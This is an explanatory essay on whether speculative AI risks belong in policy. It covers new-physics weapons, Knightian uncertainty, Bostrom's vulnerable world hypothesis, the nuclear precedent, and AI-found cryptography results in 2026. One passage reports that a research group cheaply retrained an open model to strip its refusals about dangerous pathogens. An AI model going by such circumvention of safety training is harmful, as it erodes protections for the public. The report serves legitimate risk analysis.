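# Speculative long-run AI risks in policy: new physics and low-probability catastrophes

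## What makes a risk speculative?

A speculative risk is a possible harm that has no precedent and no accepted model for calculating its probability. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought several such harms into public debate. One is that AI systems might discover new physics, meaning particles, forces or laws absent from current theory, and that someone might use the discovery to build a technology able to kill on a vast scale. Governments already regulate rare dangers, such as reactor accidents and dam failures, but engineers can estimate the probability of those from past failures and well-tested models of the equipment. They have neither for a weapon based on undiscovered physics. Scientists, philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about whether such a danger should carry any weight in policy.

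*Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that advanced AI might compress decades of research into a few years, and that new weapons might then arrive faster than governments could build safeguards. Engineered pathogens are the guide's main concern, but it also raises discoveries "perhaps involving yet to be understood physics". It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 from "unforeseen anthropogenic risks" (human-made dangers that nobody has yet identified) at 1 in 30. That figure covers all unforeseen dangers, not just new physics. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, likewise warns of superweapons "beyond today's foresight". Both cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. 80,000 Hours notes that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before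 Hiroshima, and according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s.

Many people dismiss warnings of this sort. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, called AI extinction scenarios "sci-fi" in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of a book that predicts human extinction, criticizes the use of thought experiments to support an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that people should contest the framing of the debate instead of arguing over probabilities, because the AI industry has set the terms and journalists have not asked where its warnings come from. Who gains from a warning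 does not settle whether it is true, but it matters more than usual here because, without data, the public has little to rely on except the testimony of people in the field.

Others think the stakes are so high that even a slight chance of catastrophe deserves effort. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers does not know how worried to be, but he argues for involving mathematicians because if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

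The two camps mostly answer different questions, one about evidence and the other about stakes. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) traces the disagreement to "differing thresholds for conviction". Some people want direct proof of a catastrophe before they worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, while others will act on toy models and rules of thumb.

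### Five complaints in one word

People who call a risk speculative may mean that it has never happened, has no known mechanism, requires a capability nobody yet has, has no justifiable probability estimate, or lies far in the future. A risk can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Lack of precedent is, on its own, a weak reason to call a risk speculative. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, packed with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive metal. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI risk, opens with this exercise. Although the attack is imaginary, chemists understand the explosive, physicists understand the caesium, and insurers know which buildings they cover downwind, so a company can work out what the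 attack would cost. The likelihood of such an attack is much harder to estimate.

A missing mechanism is a more serious gap. Benthall (2026) makes this complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* using the formula R = H × E × V, where risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times the vulnerability of what is exposed. People who warn of extinction can easily specify the exposure, which is everyone alive and perhaps everyone who would have lived later. For the hazard they often write only "AI", which Benthall finds far too imprecise for a discussion of human extinction. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 set off a public argument about extinction, conceded something close to this when he wrote, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," as ABC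 News reported.

The hazard is even less defined for new physics, because evidence that current theory is incomplete is not yet evidence of a weapon. The theoretical physicist Adrian Kent thinks a revolution in physics is quite likely. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) gives a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.25 to the hypothesis that gravity is not quantum, though most physicists expect that it is. Yet Kent sees "no plausible reason" to expect a transformative energy source, or the radiation weapons that might come with one, and thinks an effect on computing is more plausible.

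Defenders reply that experts have missed mechanisms before. Admiral William Leahy told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and claimed to speak "as an expert in explosives". Nielsen, who retells the story, notes that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy. The story is good evidence that a confident expert can be wrong, but much weaker evidence for dangers that nobody has described, because the physicists who built the bomb already understood the mechanism and had done the calculations.

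A risk can fall anywhere between having a known mechanism and having none. Early in the twentieth century, the scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human activity could warm the climate because they relied on different toy models. Satisfactory models only began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and consensus followed in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen places superintelligence at the toy-model stage now. Man-made warming was speculative on the evidence available in 1910, but it turned out to be real.

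Scientists can sometimes describe how a risk would cause harm before anyone is able to create it. Mirror bacteria, for example, would be built from mirror images of natural molecules, and some scientists believe that immune defences would fail to recognise them, so they could spread unchecked. Biologists can describe this danger fairly precisely, although the bacteria remain hypothetical and nobody can yet make them. A discussion of superintelligence in the online publication Lawfare responds to the objection that a capability does not yet exist by noting that aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets all once seemed unattainable, "but physics permitted them". That is a fair reply when known laws allow the technology, but it does not help with new physics, because nobody knows what undiscovered laws would permit. The list also includes only inventions that worked and omits failures such as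 perpetual motion.

Distance in time is the complaint least connected to the others. The Sun will exhaust its fuel in about five billion years, but this isn't speculative in any useful sense, because astronomers have an accepted model of the process and can check it against the remains of other stars. Meanwhile, some of the AI dangers that critics call speculative are forecast for the near future. Gowers mentions that in some circles, a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view.

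### Low probabilities and unknown ones

The remaining complaint, that nobody can justify a probability, has the longest history in economics. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation (as with dice) or from statistics (as with house fires). Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique", and gave ordinary business judgements as examples. Everyday usage ignores this distinction, so Knight would call a "speculative risk" an uncertainty.

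A risk with a known low probability should be handled differently from one whose probability is unknown. Suppose that drawing a red ball from an urn means disaster. If exactly one ball in 1,000 is known to be red, the danger is small and further draws teach nothing about it. If nobody knows how many balls are red, the danger might be far smaller or far larger, and information has value. For example, if 3 balls in 100 were red, 100 draws with replacement would have less than a 5% chance of producing no red ball, so such a run is reassuring. Critics who treat "we have no probability" as "the probability is negligible" assume the first case. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they take ignorance as a reason to think the chance is sizeable.

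Knight argued that the difference between measurable and unmeasurable dangers makes no practical difference to a person facing a single isolated decision, although economists often cite Knight in support of separating the two. In Knight's account, that person turns an opinion into a rough fraction and "feels" toward it as toward any other probability. Few decisions are truly isolated, because gains and losses tend to cancel over a lifetime, but Knight allowed an exception for a choice with one's whole fortune or life at stake. Human extinction looks like that exception on the largest scale, because no later gains could offset the loss.

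Analysts now use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model or even the list of possible outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, also counts disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues are most concerned with the missing list of outcomes. They sort catastrophes into those already observed, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Regulators assessing whether a new drug damages the liver know what liver damage looks like and lack only its frequency. With the most advanced AI, Carpenter and colleagues argue, analysts often cannot name the event whose frequency they would need to estimate, which puts the problem beyond Knight's uncertainty. The new-physics weapon is hard to place in this scheme because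 people have imagined the general category but no specific weapon within it.

### Catastrophe, extinction and expected loss

A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a very large scale. Authors set different thresholds for that scale, so a claim about catastrophe means little unless it specifies one. Nielsen has in mind events that "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Benthall asks sarcastically what outcome could be similarly bad to extinction, and the usual answer is such a loss of prospects. One candidate comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that AI-driven surveillance could create an unshakable totalitarian regime, under which people would survive without any prospect of changing how they live. The boundary between catastrophic and existential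 risks is blurry, since a war or plague that spares most people might still wreck the infrastructure survivors depend on.

Arguments about both kinds of risk rely on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1 million lives, with no loss otherwise:

(1/1,000 × 1,000,000) + (999/1,000 × 0) = 1,000 lives.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, although either a million people would die or nobody would. A certain loss of 1,000 lives has the same expected value, as does a 1 in a million chance of losing a billion. Few governments would treat the three alike, if only because a society can absorb 1,000 deaths and might not survive a billion. The expected loss also doesn't show whether the probability came from decades of accident records or one person's hunch.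 If the right probability were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be 10 lives.

The figure also leaves out how much of the danger a policy would remove. A policy that removes a tenth of it saves 100 expected lives, not 1,000. Gowers's figure of eight million assumes that the chance of extinction falls by a tenth of a percentage point, in a population of a little over eight billion. If the chance were 10% and mathematicians removed one thousandth of it, it would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and the expected saving would be about 800,000 lives.

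Multiplying a catastrophe's probability by the number of lives at stake can still correct a false sense of safety. Kent recalls pointing out in 2000 that physicists who assess an experiment must weigh impact as well as probability, and meeting resistance from colleagues. With an upper limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth, the expected loss could be as high as about 100,000 people now alive. The true chance may be zero, but Kent argues that such a loose limit cannot show an experiment to be safe. When Kent includes future generations, the upper limit on the expected loss rises to very roughly 10 trillion lives, so the result depends heavily on whose lives are counted.

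### Studying, preparing and restricting

People who ask whether a risk is too speculative for policy may mean whether to study it, prepare for it, or restrict some activity because of it. These responses cost very different amounts. If a critic who says "too speculative" has a ban in mind, and a defender who says "worth paying for" has a research grant in mind, they need not disagree.

Of the possible responses to a speculative risk, research requires the least evidence. A government can fund it without an estimate of the danger's probability, provided that nothing already rules the danger out and that the findings could change what the government does next. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios, that insurance underwriters independently estimate their probabilities and losses, and that both repeat the exercise. They expect this to temper both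 excessive pessimism and complacency. Kent also favours research, but would first compare each candidate danger with its rivals and does not want anyone "paralysed by each and every new risk hypothesis". Research can also do harm, since a team that works out in detail how to build a weapon makes it easier to build.

Preparing for a harm requires some idea of what it would look like. The Atlanta exercise gives insurers such an idea. Nobody can stockpile an antidote to an unknown weapon, but food reserves and spare hospital capacity would help after many disasters, whatever their cause, and a government may well have reason to buy them because of dangers it understands better.

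Restricting an activity requires more justification, because it takes something away from people who may have done no harm. Advocates of restriction need to explain how the activity could cause harm and give reasons to think limits would prevent it, but they don't need a precedent. Many of the scientists who had been pursuing elements of mirror life publicly abandoned the work after setting out its dangers in the journal *Science*, although no accident had occurred. They could do so because they knew which work to stop. A government worried about a weapon based on new physics would have to choose among restricting AI systems, laboratories and whole fields of theory, with no indication of which would lead to the weapon.

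The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The dilemma is mild for a research grant, which expires, but severe for a restriction on a technology that may also produce medicines and clean energy.

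## Could AI discover science that creates new dangers?

A scientific discovery can kill people only if someone turns it into a working design, gets the materials and skill to build it, and decides to use it, and the available defences then fail. AI could make each of these steps more likely, some more than others.

Suppose that a dangerous discovery has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, and that each of the four later steps has a 1 in 10 chance once the one before it has happened. The chance of a disaster is then

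1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

If AI doubled the chance of the discovery and changed nothing else, the chance of disaster would also double, to 1 in 50,000. If AI doubled all five chances, the chance of disaster would grow 32-fold, to about 1 in 3,000. These inputs are made up, and nobody has real estimates for a weapon that depends on unknown science. But the arithmetic helps explain why people who agree about how good AI will be at science can still disagree about the danger, since they may disagree about the other four steps.

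### From a discovery to a disaster

AI might find dangers that have never occurred naturally, because it would search deliberately. Ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel, freezes all the water it touches. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that something like it could be easy to make even though it has never formed by chance and killed everyone. Water molecules can take up so many arrangements that only a minute fraction have occurred on Earth in billions of years, whereas someone who understood water deeply could go straight to the dangerous ones. This weakens the case for treating our survival as evidence that such a substance would be hard to make, but it gives no reason to think that a dangerous arrangement exists.

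Nielsen (2026) writes in *Which Future?* that AlphaFold and later systems already predict protein shapes well enough for biologists to use them in designing new proteins, though the systems still have significant limits. Nielsen also points out that several findings, each only mildly worrying, can combine into something much worse. A system that has read the whole scientific literature would be good at spotting such combinations.

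AI can supply skill far more easily than materials. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion costs around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. The project that built the first atomic bombs cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The hard part was making the fissile material, and it still is. After a leading American weapons designer remarked in print that a crude bomb would be simple to make, at least two people worked out plausible designs, but nobody is known to have built one. If a danger needed only common materials, skill would matter most. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this protection can be easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to make it far more helpful with dangerous pathogens.

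Some people already want to kill on a vast scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Their chemical attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than they intended. Nielsen fears that AI would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". States are more competent and better resourced than cults, but they also have more to lose.

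Defenders would have AI too, but in *Which Future?* Nielsen doubts that this would offset the new dangers, because defence often requires a whole society to change its buildings, laws and habits, and institutions move slowly even when technology doesn't. Nielsen gives the example of fire. Anyone can start one with a match, yet by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. People still manage to live with fire, even in flammable cities, because they had time to build those defences.

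### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

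Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", his term for roughly the present state of the world. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is catastrophic but well short of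 extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A world can be vulnerable because destruction has become too easy, which Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If one person in a million were willing to do it, there would be about 8,000 such people today. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still make the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

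In a Type-2a vulnerability, ordinary people can't cause the catastrophe, but powerful states can and have strong incentives to attack. The Cold War might have been an example if technology had let whichever side struck first destroy all its opponent's weapons. Type-2b covers damage to which many people each contribute a little, and Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that emissions warmed it by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. Type-0 covers accidents, in which even careful, well-coordinated people go ahead with a technology because they wrongly believe its benefits exceed its risks. A weapon that depended on new physics could belong to Type-1 or Type-2a. If it needed a machine the size of a town, only states could build it, so searching for lone fanatics would not help.

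Bostrom thinks halting technological progress is unrealistic and would be disastrous if it worked, but that slowing particular dangerous lines of research while speeding up protective ones could help. Changing people's motives would do little against a Type-1 weapon. Suppose 100,000 people would use such a weapon, and the number needed to wreck civilisation is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Persuading half of them not to use it would save civilisation only if the number needed lay between 50,000 and 100,000, a probability of about 6%. Bostrom's own rough estimate is a 5% or 10% reduction in risk.

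The remaining options are policing and global government. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. Bostrom estimates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. A global authority would have to make reluctant states take part and stop them from using the most dangerous technologies themselves. Both would have to be in place before a dangerous discovery, because it might be misused within days or hours.

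Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect despots, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never lose power. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the urn contains black balls but rejects worldwide surveillance as an answer. Bostrom reaches no overall verdict, and says that the case for these measures is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Nobody knows that probability, whereas the harm that governments do with unchecked surveillance is well documented. The hypothesis could also be true even if the black ball were 500 years away, which would be a poor reason to make everyone wear a camera now.

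### Dangerous knowledge without runaway AI

In April 2025, Nielsen applied the hypothesis to AI, arguing that deep understanding of nature is always dual-use. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Nielsen sees no way to have had the benefits without the dangers. The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar point in 1955 when he wrote that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", a line Nielsen (2024) quotes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*.

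The danger therefore does not depend on AI escaping human control. Nielsen thinks many people are wrong to dismiss the whole subject because they find stories about rogue machines far-fetched, since an obedient AI that could find a cheap means of mass killing would be dangerous in the hands of anyone who wanted one. This means that research on making AI do what its users want may increase the danger by making powerful systems easier to sell. Nielsen also expects unrestricted systems to spread, because "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while rules about which truths to withhold depend on social agreement, and armies and companies will not all agree.

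The objection Nielsen takes most seriously is that societies have usually dealt with problems as they came up. They banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen expects this approach to keep working in the short term, but fears AI will later produce threats faster than institutions can respond.

How worrying this is depends on what remains to be discovered. Dual use implies that powerful knowledge will have harmful applications, but not that any of them will be cheap, easy and devastating. A century of quantum mechanics has yielded one kind of weapon that can destroy a city, and only nine states have it. Nielsen admits to relying partly on intuition here, and explains that a detailed argument is hard to give because any route to catastrophe that a person can already describe did not take superhuman intelligence to find. That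 is a fair point, but it leaves critics with nothing specific to check. By 2026 Nielsen preferred to ask "how vulnerable is the world?" instead of whether the hypothesis is true, and argued that the answer depends partly on institutions and on which technologies people choose to develop first.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of how a scientific discovery can become dangerous within a few years. James Chadwick identified the neutron, an uncharged particle in the atomic nucleus, in 1932. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk in annoyance, and thought of the chain reaction. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, each of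 those could split another nucleus, and eighty doublings would turn one split into about a trillion trillion.

Szilard did not know of a nucleus that would behave this way. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken apart, but few people paid attention. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it as fission, the splitting of the nucleus. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, less than seven years after the experiment.

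Admiral Leahy, who was sure that the bomb would never go off, was an expert on chemical explosives. A chemical explosion rearranges electrons and releases a few electronvolts (a unit of energy) per molecule, while the fission of a single uranium nucleus releases about 200 million, so Leahy's experience gave him no feel for a nuclear explosion. Nielsen remarks that the Hiroshima bomb sounds absurd to anyone who has never heard of nuclear weapons, because two inert lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, destroy a city when they come together quickly. Rutherford's error is more instructive, since nuclear physics was his own field. He was right about the reactions known in 1933, which consumed more energy than they gave back, but physicists had not yet discovered fission.

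Whether the bomb came from new physics depends on the starting date. In 1931, physics still lacked the neutron and a proper account of the force that binds nuclei together, so the bomb did depend on new physics from that point. By 1938, Meitner and Frisch could explain fission without any new particle or law, using an existing model of the nucleus as a drop of liquid and Einstein's relation between mass and energy, which was more than thirty years old. The evidence had arguably been available since Fermi's experiments four years earlier, so the missing step was an interpretation of the sort an AI might supply.

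### Could undiscovered physics matter at everyday scales?

The best physical argument against a new-physics weapon rests on how much more physicists know about matter now than they did in 1931. The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that any undiscovered particle or force must be too weak, too heavy or too short-lived to affect ordinary matter noticeably.

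The argument starts from effective field theory, the framework physicists use to describe particles and forces. An effective theory specifies the range of energies and interaction strengths over which it holds. Once experiments have confirmed it within that range, discoveries outside the range will not overturn it there. Engineers can still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, for example, even though relativity superseded it. The Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity, has passed tests over the whole range that matters for chemistry, biology and present technology.

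If an unknown particle pushed or pulled on ordinary atoms strongly enough to be useful, quantum field theory implies that physicists could also produce it by smashing ordinary particles together. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per molecule and nuclear reactions involve millions per nucleus, while the largest colliders reach trillions, so colliders should already have made any such particle. A new force that acted over longer distances would have disturbed sensitive laboratory measurements of gravity between objects. Any force that has escaped those measurements is too weak to be useful. Carroll gives the pion, found in 1947, as the last discovery of this kind that anyone has put to use.

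Nobody knows what dark matter is or how gravity behaves inside a black hole, and Carroll's argument allows for great surprises about both. But it counts heavily against a bomb or power source that draws on an unknown force in ordinary materials. New heavy particles offer no easy way around this, because making one takes at least as much energy as its mass contains. A weapon would gain energy only if the new particle triggered the release of energy already stored in ordinary matter, a possibility physicists have examined for their own colliders.

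The argument also depends on quantum field theory being the right framework. If quantum mechanics failed in some unexplored conditions, the limits on new particles might not hold there. Some physicists take revisions this deep seriously, even if they do not expect them to lead to a weapon. Kent, for example, has doubts about whether gravity is quantum.

The same argument would not have ruled out the atomic bomb in 1930, because physicists then had no tested theory of the nucleus and could be confident only about processes at chemical energies. Today's theory covers energies far above those of nuclear reactions, so physicists have a much better reason to dismiss unknown forces than Rutherford had to dismiss nuclear power.

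Carroll's argument does not rule out unnoticed consequences of known laws. A chemist can know the equations for electrons and nuclei without knowing what every molecule will do. In 1954, American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, though no law of physics had to be revised to explain the result. Bostrom relates that the scientists had assumed one form of lithium in the bomb would play no part in the reaction, but it contributed more energy than the other form.

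Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers most flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so one intense spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would find this hard to believe until they understood the chemistry, and then they could easily start such a fire. Nielsen designed the planet to be vulnerable, so the example is not evidence that the Earth is vulnerable too. It does show that a civilisation could know the fundamental laws of physics and still miss a disaster that follows from them.

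The phrase "new physics" is therefore probably misleading about the source of the danger. If AI does discover a new means of mass killing, it is much more likely to come from biology, chemistry or known physics than from an undiscovered force. Scientists in those fields can often check a suspected danger by calculation or small experiments, which makes the risk less speculative.

### Ideas and experiments

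Another objection is that science is more often short of observations than of ideas. Chadwick needed a laboratory to find the neutron, and Hahn and Strassmann needed one to find barium. As Nielsen reports this view, an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little, because much of science depends on facts that someone has to observe, sometimes over many years.

The need for experiments limits how much AI can speed up science. If a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five of experiments, an AI that thinks instantly still needs five years, so it only doubles the pace. If experiments take only one of the ten years, the pace goes up tenfold. Nielsen expects robots to gather data faster too, but accepts that some bottlenecks will remain and new ones will appear. Dangerous experiments also tend to need equipment and staff, which governments can monitor more easily than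 thinking. The need for experiments is a weaker objection where the data already exist but nobody has understood them, as with uranium between 1934 and 1938.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed testing that case by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal described the proposal in *'It's Soon'* (2026). By 1911, astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, so much of the evidence was already available. An AI that passed would have found a new law of nature by thought alone, but it would not have found a weapon. General relativity's best-known practical use is correcting the clocks on navigation satellites.

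### What AI had discovered by December 2026

The results so far fit the view that experiments are the bottleneck. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, which needs no laboratory and where a computer can check a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s.

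AI has produced real but narrower results in physics. Early in 2026 OpenAI and a group of academic physicists reported that GPT-5.2 had found a formula for certain interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had generally assumed that these interactions did not occur. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published dozens of gravitational-wave detector designs, found with an AI search, that should be more sensitive than the ones people had planned. Physicists at Emory University trained a neural network on the motion of dust particles in plasma (an electrically charged gas) and used it to identify forces between the particles that earlier theory had described wrongly.

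None of these results added a particle, a force or a fundamental law. The gluon formula follows from the Standard Model, and the plasma forces follow from ordinary electromagnetism. They are unnoticed consequences of known laws, a category that Carroll's argument leaves open, and no one has suggested that they are dangerous. A new-physics weapon would require a different kind of discovery. However, these results are weak evidence of what later systems will find, since AI was advancing quickly at the end of 2026.

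### The lattice results

Cryptography is the field where AI has come closest to a discovery that threatens something people depend on. Most online secrets rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, an older system that is still widely used, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor them quickly, but no one has built one large enough to do so.

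Governments prepared anyway. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements that would resist quantum computers, and in 2024 it published the first standards. One reason not to wait is that an enemy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. If a secret has to last ten years and switching to new encryption takes seven, a quantum computer that can break the old encryption within seventeen years is already a problem. By December 2026, about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, used ML-KEM, one of the new standards (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

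ML-KEM and a related standard for digital signatures, ML-DSA, hide secrets in lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) explains that such a grid is easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard without one. Both standards use structured lattices, whose points follow an extra pattern that makes the systems faster but might also help an attacker.

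On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. Three of the papers support the security of lattice systems. The other describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic also published Lean versions of the proofs, which let computers check the reasoning. The papers followed two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA.

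The attack beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. A simplified example shows how an algorithm can be a breakthrough and still be useless. Suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ n)⁴. For a key of size 256, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one needs 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The two take equally many steps at a key size of 65,536, and beyond that the new attack needs fewer, by a growing margin. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic".

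The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 experts, saw the results before publication. It found that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) operations even against the lowest security level of the standards, Martin reports. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no improvement against lattices without the extra structure. It expected researchers to make the attack more efficient, and could not say whether the attack would ever let a quantum computer break the standards. It advised organisations to continue the switch, use the highest security level their systems support, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics. NIST said on 3 December, in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026), that it had assessed the results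 and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic still ranked both standards among the strongest available, but said that the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, Newsroom America reports.

A separate and more worrying announcement came the same week, on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and distinct from Anthropic's lattice research. The NCSC's chief technology officer would not say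 which algorithms it affected or whether it involved quantum computers (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). The NCSC also advised switching urgently, and warned in *Cryptographic agility* (2026) that cryptography was developing faster than people were used to. Companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the call for speed (Chowdhary, *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, 2026).

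Defenders of precaution can fairly cite this as a case where governments spent years preparing for a machine that did not exist, and were better placed when AI produced surprises. But the case differs from a new-physics weapon in ways that favoured early action. Shor had supplied an exact mechanism, so officials knew which systems were at risk and could test the replacements. The remedy was new software, which is expensive to install everywhere but doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. It was also incomplete, because the switch moved much of the world's traffic onto the structured lattices that Claude then found a way to attack. Most users of ML-KEM pair it with an older algorithm, so an attacker with today's computers would have to break both. A large quantum computer could break the older algorithm, leaving ML-KEM as the only protection.

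The unpublished discovery raises a dilemma that Szilard also faced. As Bostrom describes it, scientists who explain a dangerous idea help to spread it, but if they keep it secret they struggle to persuade anyone to act. In December 2026 officials asked organisations to replace their encryption faster because of a finding they would not describe. They could do this with some success because the request matched advice the organisations had heard for years. A warning about a secret physics discovery would have no such advice behind it, so the public would have to decide how far to trust the people giving the warning.

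## How have physicists judged experiments that might destroy the Earth?

In 1942, during secret work on the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the explosion made the surrounding air hot enough, fusion might heat the next layer of air and spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

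### Igniting the atmosphere

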